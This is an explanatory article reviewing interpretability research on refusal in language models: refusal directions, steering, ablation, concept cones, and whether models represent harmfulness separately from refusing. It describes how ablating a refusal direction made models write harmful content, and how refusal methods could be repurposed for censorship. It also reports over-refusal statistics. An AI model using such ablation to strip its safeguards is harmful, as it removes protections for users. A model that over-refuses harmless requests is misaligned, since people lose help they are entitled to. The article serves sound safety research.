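# Can refusal training be tied to real hazards, or does it work for any topic?

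## What would it mean for refusal to be specific to a hazard?

Refusal is when a language model declines a request, usually with a short stock reply such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Language models are programs that write text one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with extra training in how to respond. Part of that training, called refusal training, teaches them to decline certain requests. Developers use it mainly to keep their models from helping people build weapons, break into computers or hurt someone.

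Developers also teach models to refuse requests that endanger nobody. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for model behavior, models should decline to explain how to multiply a dangerous pathogen, but also to provide the full lyrics of a copyrighted song or a way around a newspaper's paywall (OpenAI, 2025). Some models also decline political subjects. Refusal training may therefore teach a model something about danger, or it may teach a general way of declining that the trainer can apply to any subject.

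### How a model learns to refuse

A model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. At that stage, it will continue a request for bomb-making instructions much as it would continue a recipe. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of requests, each paired with the response they want. This training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until responses like those become likely.

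Refusal training pairs some requests with refusals, but nothing in a pair shows which property of the request called for the refusal. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) mixed about 10,000 refusals into a large set of ordinary conversations. In some runs they also added about 1,000 contrast examples, which are harmless requests that closely resemble ones the model should refuse. Safety was one of five categories in their refusal data, and the others included questions too incomplete to answer and tasks the model had no tools for. They used the same training procedure for all five.

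Preference training often follows fine-tuning. The trainer supplies two responses to the same request and marks one as better, and the training raises the probability of that response relative to the other. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) used 10,000 such comparisons on harmful requests and 10,000 on harmless ones. For the harmful requests, the better response was a refusal and the worse was a harmful answer. In one version of the harmless set, the better response was a helpful answer and the worse was a refusal. The two stages can teach different things. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, fine-tuning taught the model to phrase refusals fluently. Preference training reduced refusals of harmless requests to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful request in the test.

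A newer approach trains models on the written rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that earlier methods forced models to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples", because developers used the rules only to label training data and never showed them to the models. OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful but not trained in safety. The developers put the relevant rules before each request, let the model reason and answer, and then delete the rules from the record. Fine-tuning on these records teaches the model to recall the rules when they are not in the prompt. Finally, a second model that has the rules scores new answers, and the first model learns from the scores.

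The trainer still chooses the rules. *STAR-1* (2025), an open version of the procedure, sorts requests into eight safety categories and gives each a written policy with an objective and rules for responding. A trainer could add a ninth policy, on labour disputes, without changing any other step.

### Topic, hazard and intent

Making a pathogen more transmissible is a hazard within the topic of biology, but most questions about biology don't involve it. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should confirm that the US government regulates Ebola as a Select Agent, and should refuse to explain how to grow a tiny sample of a pathogen into a usable quantity. Similarly, one of Anthropic's hard constraints for Claude forbids it from ever giving significant uplift to a bioweapons attack, but doesn't restrict the rest of biology.

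Intent is a third matter, since the same information can serve a good purpose or a bad one. Under the Model Spec a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for should get a list, while someone who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting should not, although OpenAI concedes that a thief could misuse the shopkeeper's list. (The examples come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition close to the old one in philosophy and practice.)

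Refusal training that relies on intent can miss the hazard. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one worded slightly more suspiciously. A trainer could avoid this problem by having the model refuse whole topics, with a rule such as "never answer virology requests", but the model would then turn away students and researchers.

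Yuan and colleagues propose judging the answer instead of the request. During training, each answer receives a reward *r = h × s*, where *h* measures helpfulness and *s* measures compliance with the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A plainly unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and receives no reward, however useful it is. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a model trained this way matched a refusal-trained counterpart on safety and scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness. This ties training more closely to the hazard, although *s* still depends on a policy that somebody wrote.

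### Tools for looking inside a model

Answers alone cannot show how a model arrived at a refusal, so researchers also study its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while it reads and writes. A direction is a fixed pattern in those numbers whose strength tracks some property, for instance whether a text is in French. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a refusal direction by simple subtraction. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations in each group, and took the difference:

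*r* = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. When Arditi and colleagues added *r*, the model refused to list three health benefits of yoga. Ablation removes a direction to test whether a behaviour depends on it. With *r* ablated, a model that had refused to write a defamatory article about a US president wrote one. Researchers also look for a harmfulness direction, which would separate requests the model internally treats as harmful from those it treats as harmless, whether or not it refuses them.

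A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might be active on passages about viruses and another on apologies, and a researcher can ablate either one alone.

### Three senses of "specific"

Refusal is specific in *behaviour* if the model declines dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, including harmless ones on the same topic. Measuring this requires only the model's responses. The usual failure is over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a user who types "legal insider trading" might get a warning about crime instead of an explanation of how executives can lawfully sell their shares. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, includes 250 safe prompts worded to look dangerous, alongside unsafe ones. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025)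 ran two generations of Meta's Llama models on it. The newer model was far more specific in this sense. Llama 2 (7B) refused the unsafe prompts with an average probability of 0.99 and the safe ones with 0.32; for Llama 3.1 (8B) the figures were 0.94 and 0.07.

Refusal is specific in *mechanism* if the model decides whether to refuse based on features of danger. Good behaviour does not establish this, because a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists this among the reasons models depart from the Spec.

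Refusal is specific in *method* if nobody can aim the same procedure at another topic. Repurposing means using a method built for dangerous requests to make a model refuse a harmless subject. Cyberey and Evans argue that safety training and censorship share one objective, to keep a model from producing what its trainer does not want, and that which name people use depends on their values. Their argument is about aims, so it takes experiments to find out whether repurposing is as easy in practice as the original use.

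### A toy detector and a switch

A hypothetical machine shows how the senses differ. Its detector scores each request from 0 to 1 on four features: pathogen enhancement, labour strikes, practical detail, and whether the sentence opens with a command. The machine multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If the sum exceeds a threshold of 1.0, a switch flips and the machine prints a refusal.

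The request "Explain how to make this flu strain spread more easily" scores 0.9 on pathogen enhancement, 0 on strikes, 0.8 on practical detail and 1 on the command form. The designer gives pathogen enhancement a weight of 1.0, practical detail a weight of 0.5, and the other two features a weight of 0. The sum is (1.0 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 1.3, and the machine refuses. "Explain how to organise a strike at a warehouse" has the same scores for practical detail and the command form, but scores 0 on pathogen enhancement and 0.9 on strikes. Its sum is 0.4, and the machine answers. A factual question about Ebola that scores 0.1 on pathogen enhancement and 0 on everything else has a sum of 0.1.

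In a second setting, the designer moves the weight of 1.0 from pathogen enhancement to labour strikes and changes nothing else. In a third, the designer puts a single weight of 1.3 on the command form.

| Request | Weight on pathogen enhancement | Weight on labour strikes | Weight on command form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to make this flu strain spread more easily | 1.3, refuses | 0.4, answers | 1.3, refuses |
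| Is Ebola on the US list of regulated pathogens? | 0.1, answers | 0.0, answers | 0.0, answers |
| Explain how to organise a strike at a warehouse | 0.4, answers | 1.3, refuses | 1.3, refuses |

The switch uses the same threshold and produces the same refusal in all three columns. With the weight on pathogen enhancement, the machine's behaviour is specific to a hazard, and its detector responds to danger. But its method isn't specific at all, because one edit would make it censor trade unionists.

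With the weight on the command form, the machine handles both biology requests correctly even though it has no information about danger. A tester who tried only those two would miss the problem, which the warehouse request reveals. Real training data can encourage the same shortcut. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that its safety data originally paired short task requests ("Write...", "Explain...") almost only with refusals. The researchers added harmless requests of the same form so that a model could not rely on the wording.

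Jain and colleagues built something close to this machine's switch, though real models do not contain the machine as drawn. They trained a model to begin every refusal with a special marker, then let the user set how probable the marker must be before the model refuses. Raising that threshold makes the model refuse less without retraining, and this works for unanswerable questions as well as dangerous ones.

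### Two rival hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that a language model's refusal is a general switch. The model may well have good detectors for danger, but they feed a later stage that responds the same way whichever detector triggers it, as in the toy. If so, a refusal direction computed from a harmless topic the model has learned to decline should nearly match the direction computed from dangerous requests, and ablating either should end both kinds of refusal. Training the model to refuse a new topic should take few examples. The model should also be able to refuse a request about strikes while its activations still represent the request as harmless.

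The rival hypothesis is that the mechanism is danger-bound, meaning that features of danger produce the refusal directly, with no neutral stage in between. Ablating those features should then end refusal of dangerous requests, and steering a model towards refusal should make it represent harmless requests as dangerous. If such a model is trained to decline questions about strikes, it should either build a second mechanism with its own direction, which should take more examples, or come to treat strikes as dangerous. The latter change should also appear in other tasks, such as rating how risky a strike is.

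Some results fit both hypotheses. When the steered model refused the yoga question, its answer included the claim that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". On the general-switch hypothesis, the added direction triggered a refusal, and the model then generated a justification for it. On the danger-bound hypothesis, the direction itself represented danger, and the answer reflected that. The experiment can't decide between them because the harmful and harmless requests used to compute *r* differed both in how dangerous they were and in whether the model would refuse them. A test that separates the hypotheses needs requests that differ in only one of these ways.

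If refusal were tied to danger, repurposing it for other topics would be harder but not impossible. A developer who could not directly train a model to refuse requests about strikes might still teach it that strikes are dangerous, and the model would then refuse those requests like any others it classed as dangerous.

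## Is refusal inside a model one general switch?

The best-known evidence for a general switch dates from 2024, when Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used difference-in-means, which subtracts one average of activations from another, at every layer and at several positions near the end of the prompt, then kept the single vector with the strongest effect on refusal. Researchers who steer with such a vector can first multiply it by a number, *α*, to set how strongly it steers the model. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, drawn from a set of 100, that they would normally have answered. Removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests.

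The 13 models came from five families, and their developers had used two kinds of safety training, so the finding doesn't depend on one company's training method. But Arditi and colleagues conceded that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, or might have no simple meaning. They had also put all the harmful requests into one group, so they could not tell whether refusals for other reasons work the same way.

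### From one direction to a cone

Subtracting two averages gives only one direction at each point in the model, so it cannot reveal whether others would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a search instead. They started from random vectors and adjusted them step by step until they controlled refusal while leaving the answers to harmless requests alone. The search found whole regions of directions that have this effect. The researchers call such a region a concept cone. It contains every vector of the form

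*λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ

where the vectors *b* are at right angles to each other, no weight *λ* is negative, and at least one is above zero. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The mixture 0.8*b*₁ + 0.6*b*₂ is inside it and *b*₁ − *b*₂ is outside. Negative weights would spoil the cone, because subtracting a refusal direction pushes the model towards answering.

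Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions at random from each cone and measured how well each one controlled refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, but this decline was smaller in larger models. The researchers suggest this is because larger models use more numbers for each activation, with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

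A five-dimensional cone doesn't necessarily contain five separate mechanisms. Two directions at right angles don't overlap at the layer where a researcher measures them, but later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, and found that removing either one also weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, which they call representational independence. It uses cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way: 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. Two directions *a* and *b* pass if, for the activations *x* at every layer,

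cos(*x*, *a*) = cos(*x* with *b* removed, *a*) and cos(*x*, *b*) = cos(*x* with *a* removed, *b*)

Removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears in the activations. The researchers found several refusal directions that nearly met this standard. Each affected refusal much more than a random direction did, although each new one was weaker than the last. In a small Gemma model, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that they control different parts of refusal.

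A search of this kind can find directions that a model responds to but seldom uses. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this concern by showing that changes to the wording of a prompt could weaken one of the independent directions. They also acknowledge that they trained all their directions towards the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. More importantly, every direction in a cone came from the same mixture of dangerous requests. The cones therefore show that more than one direction can control refusal, but not that separate directions handle separate dangers, such as weapons and fraud.

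### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, and a general switch should control those refusals too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 (9B), Llama 3 (8B) and Qwen (7B). Six are based on safety or content policy, including refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, and advice that only a qualified professional should give. Two concern the model's abilities, covering tasks it has no tools for and requests that treat it as a person. Two more cover requests too incomplete or too indeterminate to answer. The last comes from XSTest, the test for over-refusal. For each kind, the researchers computed a direction from 32 requests the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

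The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 on Gemma. The directions for hate speech and crime nearly matched, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and XSTest were almost at right angles, at −0.06. Random sampling of requests cannot explain the differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same kind of request had average similarities of about 0.96 or higher.

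Still, 0.5 is a lot of overlap. Gemma's activations at this size contain 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in such a space almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Some of the overlap may come from the method. Ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless requests, so any peculiarity of that pool would appear in all ten.

Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each direction and tested it on 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. At full strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on Llama and no effect on Qwen, which still refused about 50% of requests.

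At lower strengths, the directions were easier to tell apart. The table gives results for eight of the 11 directions on Gemma, where full strength was 100. The last column shows the reason the model gave most often when the researchers steered it on 25 harmful requests it would have refused anyway.

| Kind of request behind the direction | Cosine with the crime direction | Harmless requests refused at strength 60 | Commonest reason given |
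|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 1.00 | 100% | Safety (88%) |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 100% | Safety (72%) |
| Professional advice | 0.80 | 100% | Safety (100%) |
| XSTest | 0.72 | 96% | Safety (60%) |
| Indeterminate requests | 0.57 | 71% | Lack of ability (92%) |
| Tasks without tools | 0.48 | 69% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.41 | 66% | Lack of ability (100%) |
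| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 47% | Unclear request (76%) |

The reasons models give for refusing count against a mechanism tied to danger. If refusal always depended on features representing danger, a model steered towards refusing should mention danger. But when the researchers steered one model along the direction for being treated as a person and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it mostly explained that it was an AI and could not act in the real world. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, Llama and Qwen, which most often gave safety reasons when steered along the "person" direction (48% and 64% of cases, respectively).

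The directions for professional advice and crime have a cosine of 0.80, even though a question about tax law or a sore knee is much less dangerous than a request for help with a crime. The model may have a common way of declining whatever its developer has ruled out. Or it may treat unqualified advice as a hazard, which is plausible because bad medical advice can injure people. A cleaner test would use a plainly harmless subject that a developer simply forbade, but none of the 11 kinds fits that description.

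To find out why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. For each kind of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. At one layer of Gemma, 893 of the 16,384 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. Some features outside this shared core appeared for only one or a few kinds, such as features linked to legal disclaimers or to short replies saying the request wasn't understood.

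The figure of 893 may overstate how much the kinds have in common. Only a small share of the features is active on any one request, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that have little to do with refusal, and those could easily be the same in every list. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers averaged only the ten highest-ranked features for each kind into a direction and steered Gemma with it. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 65% to 100% of the harmless requests, while directions built from randomly chosen features had a much smaller effect.

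Some of the shared features were not tied to one subject. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label each feature based on the prompts that activated it most. From prompts about crime, GPT-4 labelled one feature as requests for malware and doxxing. From prompts about tasks the model can't do, it labelled the same feature as requests to translate or transcribe attached media. A feature that activates on both is unlikely to detect danger, and could be closer to a sign that the model is about to decline.

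### Topic or reason?

The 11 kinds of refusal differ in subject matter as well as in the reason for refusing. A direction computed from requests about hate speech might therefore track the topic of prejudice, and one computed from incomplete requests might track another topic those prompts happen to mention. If directions followed topics, a refusal direction for biology would differ from one for politics, and moving refusal from one topic to the other would take more work.

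Joad and colleagues first had a language model sort the requests into 18 subject areas without seeing which kind of refusal each belonged to. Politics and law appeared in all 11 kinds, and technology and health in ten each. The largest area, violence and weapons, made up only 12% of the requests. The kinds of refusal therefore don't correspond neatly to topics.

In a follow-up experiment on Gemma, the researchers had a language model rewrite the 32 requests used to compute a direction. Each rewritten request kept its subject but invited a different kind of refusal. The researchers then computed a new direction from the rewritten requests, used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful requests, and counted how often Gemma gave the intended reason for refusing.

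| Rewriting | Target reason | Before (of 50) | After (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to lack of ability | Lack of ability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety to unclear request | Unclear request | 14 | 11 |
| Safety to unsupported format | Lack of ability | 6 | 5 |
| Unclear request to safety | Safety | 26 | 33 |
| Lack of ability to safety | Safety | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported format to safety | Safety | 26 | 30 |

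In one case the new direction changed the model's answer to a question about human taxidermy from calling the practice illegal to explaining that, as an AI, it could not perform actions in the world. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. Four of the six rewritings moved the count the right way, but only the first moved it far, and chance could explain shifts of four to seven in 50. The researchers think the other two failed because an obviously harmful request draws a safety refusal however it is phrased.

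So the evidence that the topic of a refusal matters little is stronger than the evidence that the reason for it matters a lot. The evidence about topic is also more important for repurposing, because it suggests that a refusal direction learned from one subject contains little that ties it to that subject.

### "I don't know" and "I won't"

A model may decline to give someone's phone number because it has no information about that person or because sharing the number would violate their privacy. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of refusal in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlling for topic and wording much more tightly than Joad and colleagues could. They built 213 sets of four matched requests. In each set, one request is unanswerable because it concerns something invented or unsupported, and one is answerable but unsafe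 or private. The other two are near-copies of these without the reason for refusing.

Subtracting each near-copy from its partner gives one direction for refusals based on missing knowledge and another for refusals based on safety. The researchers studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in its original form and after extra training in both kinds of refusal. The two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

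Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part and a part specific to its type. With each direction scaled to length 1, the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine between the directions, so they aren't further support. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.70, the part of each along the line halfway between them must have length √((1 + 0.70) / 2) ≈ 0.92.

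In their next experiment, they trained a simple classifier to tell unsafe requests from their safe near-copies, then used it to tell unanswerable requests from their answerable near-copies. It was right 80% to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on missing knowledge and tested on safety was right only 58% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The gap appeared in all six models.

Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared component, perhaps because alignment training strengthened it. A more mundane explanation is that the classifier may have learned to spot invented names, which often appear in the unanswerable requests. That could explain its score of about 95% on those requests, but it wouldn't help with questions about privacy or crime. Under either explanation, the two types of refusal have much in common but are not interchangeable.

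In the researchers' account, a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and features in the last layers then supply the grounds. When they projected both directions onto the part specific to missing knowledge, the values stayed close to zero through most of the network and split sharply in the final layers. They also translated the final-layer directions into vocabulary. The shared direction favoured words like "sorry" over words like "sure", while the contrast between the two types separated "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy".

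That is good evidence about where the wording comes from, but weaker evidence that the model decides to refuse before it has found a reason, because something in the request has to trigger the process. The classifiers also performed differently on the two types from the early layers onwards, so information about the type was present long before the final split. These results would fit a general switch that separate detectors can activate, with the explanation added at the end.

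### What a strong push can hide

Even if steering along any of 11 directions makes a model refuse, refusal may not be one mechanism. A model could have two separate circuits, one for refusing dangerous requests and one for refusing incomplete ones, and steering either strongly enough would produce a refusal. A model with a single shared switch would give the same result, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two.

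In Joad and colleagues' measurements, Gemma refuses nearly everything when the directions are added at full strength, so their effects can't differ much. Joad and colleagues describe the near-identical effects as the high-strength limit of curves that can still be told apart at moderate strength. None of the directions confines refusal to its own category when added to every request at that strength.

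Strong steering can also push activations well outside their normal range. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examined directions that make a model carry out a particular task, and noted that they were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the model. In a Llama model, the right direction for the task scored 0.82 on a normalised scale of effect, while four comparison directions of equal size scored 0.09 or less. In a Qwen model, the right direction scored 0.54, but three comparison directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Testing only the right direction in Qwen would have wrongly suggested that it was special. The experiments did not involve refusal, but they show why a successful steering result should be compared with the effects of other directions.

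Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason for caution. For a small push, the change in a model's output is roughly *αJv*, where *v* is the steering vector and *J* is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the activations. In most models some vectors *v*₀ have no effect on the output, which means that *Jv*₀ = 0. Then

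*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

and the vectors *v* and *v* + *v*₀ produce the same behaviour. There are infinitely many such vectors, so success in steering cannot identify the one that the model itself uses.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, in two small models. Vectors from two different methods had similar effects even when they pointed in quite different directions, in one case with a cosine of −0.54. Some of that agreement may be because neither vector had much effect. The algebra also holds only for small pushes, and the pushes that cause blanket refusal are large. Still, steering alone can't show whether 11 different directions with the same effect are 11 routes to one mechanism or one direction plus a lot of irrelevant difference.

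Removing a direction from a model can reveal more than adding it, because removal tests whether a behaviour depends on that direction. Joad and colleagues removed one safety direction from Gemma and tested the model on requests it had previously refused. It no longer refused any of the requests in the hate speech and crime categories, but it still declined 34% to 45% of those that were incomplete, indeterminate, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as a person. If the strictest version of the general-switch hypothesis were true, all of these refusals should have disappeared.

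*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports a cleaner separation in the same Gemma model, between refusing requests for harmful content and refusing to reveal its hidden instructions. The directions for these two types of refusal were about 75 degrees apart (cosine 0.25). The model initially refused every request of both types. Switching off the sparse-autoencoder features linked to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests to 55%, while refusals to reveal instructions stayed at 100%. Switching off the features linked to questions about the model itself cut refusals to reveal instructions to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests were still at 95%. Switching off random features changed neither rate.

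Adding the harmful-content direction to questions about hidden instructions left the model's decisions mostly unchanged. It still refused more than 80% of the time, but its refusals used more language about danger and illegality. Words and phrases from a list on those topics rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random directions of the same size. When asked for the text of its safety guidelines with the direction added, the model warned that the information could be used to harm others, instead of introducing itself as an AI assistant. In another experiment, activating the harmful-content features led the model to call learning Spanish potentially dangerous.

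This helps explain why the steered model called yoga harmful. The direction that Arditi and colleagues added seems to have carried the language of danger along with the push to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova found that a direction computed in the same way had a cosine of 0.68 with their harmful-content direction and 0.24 with their direction for questions about the model, and they regard it as a mixture of components. The steered model's answer therefore doesn't establish that it had come to judge yoga dangerous.

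The effects were unequal, as adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests raised the frequency of phrases such as "as an AI" only from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that the harmful-content direction carries both a judgement about the request and some of the language of refusal, whereas the self-reference direction mostly carries the judgement. They used only ten requests of each type to compute the directions and 10 to 20 to test them. The list of danger words also included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise in danger words reflects a more formulaic style. The main vocabulary effect reappeared in a weaker form in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

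Khindkar and Povarova considered whether the model might have two separate refusal circuits or two detectors that feed a shared refuser. They favour separate circuits, because features for questions about the model already had some effect at layer 9 of 42, while those for harmful content had almost none until layer 20. But two detectors could also work at different depths, so this doesn't rule out a shared refuser. And at layer 31, switching off the harmful-content features began to weaken refusals of questions about the model too, as would happen if there were a shared refuser near the end of the network.

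*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) gives more direct evidence for a shared last stage. It traces the path that a push toward refusal takes through the later layers of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. In two of the models, the study also compared vectors obtained by three methods. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, yet their paths overlapped by about 90%, and the path found for one vector also worked for the others. Random paths twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

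Different steering vectors can therefore affect the output by the same route. But Cheng and colleagues computed all three vectors by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so they didn't test whether an "I don't know" refusal also takes that route. They also didn't study how a model recognizes danger. When they froze the part of the model that determines which earlier words it attends to, steering lost only 9% of its effect. Steering acts mostly after the model has read the request, which is why it can produce a refusal whatever the request says.

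Most of these experiments also measured activations just before the model begins its reply, so they could miss a harmfulness direction that forms earlier, while the model is still reading. The evidence so far fits a model with partly separate detectors and a large shared component that produces refusals. It fits poorly with a single switch that accounts for every refusal or a mechanism that only danger can trigger.

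### Small models and written reasoning

All of this work requires access to activations, so it uses open models, most of them small. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but only on safety refusals, and warned that their finding might not hold for larger or proprietary systems. The comparisons between kinds of refusal come from models of 9 billion parameters or fewer. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models above 70 billion, where they think richer internal circuitry could separate the directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found higher-dimensional cones in larger Qwen models, which is consistent with that possibility.

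Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model of this type and found that steering along one direction was less effective at changing its decision to refuse. The written reasoning supported the refusal and partly counteracted the steering. They conclude that the refusal depends on both the activations and the text, although they tested only one model and did not establish which reasoning steps mattered. If they are right, a switch found in the activations is only part of how such a model refuses. The text may matter even more in models trained by deliberative alignment, which recall written safety rules as they reason.

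## Do models represent danger separately from refusing?

Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds a few markers after the user's words to show that the model should now reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when these markers are missing. The request is the same either way, so refusal seems to form partly at the markers, after the model has read the whole request. Researchers had usually looked only at activations on the prompt's last token. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

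### Four groups of requests

They sorted requests into four groups. Two contain requests that a model handled correctly: harmful ones it refused and harmless ones it answered. The average activations of these two groups serve as reference points. The other two groups contain the model's mistakes, which are harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. Each mistake matches one reference point in harmfulness and the other in how the model responded, so the one its activations are closer to indicates whether they track danger or refusal.

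| Mistake | Closer to, at the end of the request | Closer to, at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, a model's activations group by whether the request is dangerous, but a few tokens later they group by whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens and found that only the last token of the request tracked danger in every model they studied.

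The researchers raise another possible explanation for the pattern at the end of the template. A model may answer a harmful request because it has misjudged the request as harmless. In that case, the later activations would still track harm, but inaccurately.

Zhao and colleagues used steering to test whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They computed a harmfulness direction by comparing activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request, and a refusal direction by comparing activations for refused and accepted requests at the end of the template. Their slides report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by counting refusals.

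### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which recognizing danger and refusing call for opposite words. They restate a request, such as one to make a cake, as something the user wants to do, then ask the model, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that represents the request as dangerous should answer "Certainly", which normally begins a helpful answer.

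The model answers "No" without steering. Adding the harmfulness direction changes its answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No".

The harmfulness direction produces a refusal in an ordinary conversation but "Certainly" in this test. A direction that only made particular words more likely could not easily do both, so this is good evidence that the harmfulness direction represents a judgement about the request.

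The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the model's normal answer about a cake and the sort of word that a push towards refusal would favour. The researchers' slides give a second example. When the request is to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", but with the refusal direction added it answers "No". Taken literally, this answer denies that a bomb could cause harm, but it is more likely that the direction favours negative words. If so, it could hide an increase in how dangerous the model considers the cake, so the test can't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged. Khindkar and Povarova's finding that a similar direction carries some of the language of danger is another reason to doubt that it does.

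A reader pointed out in a comment on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that their refusal direction may work at a shallow level by prompting words of refusal. They also said that without the two set answers, the steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes answers something like "No".

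The cake example still counts against the danger-bound hypothesis, though less decisively than it first appears to.

### Where the separation appears

The harmfulness and refusal directions come from different tokens, so the low cosine between them could partly reflect position instead of meaning. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks this in Llama 3.1 (8B) by computing a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. At layer 27, near the end of the network, the harmfulness directions from the request and the reply remained aligned, as did the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly at right angles to each other. Position alone therefore can't explain the separation at that layer.

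At layer 12, however, all four directions were entangled. A direction from the middle of this model could easily mix harmfulness with refusal. Chua and colleagues found the same overall structure in five model families.

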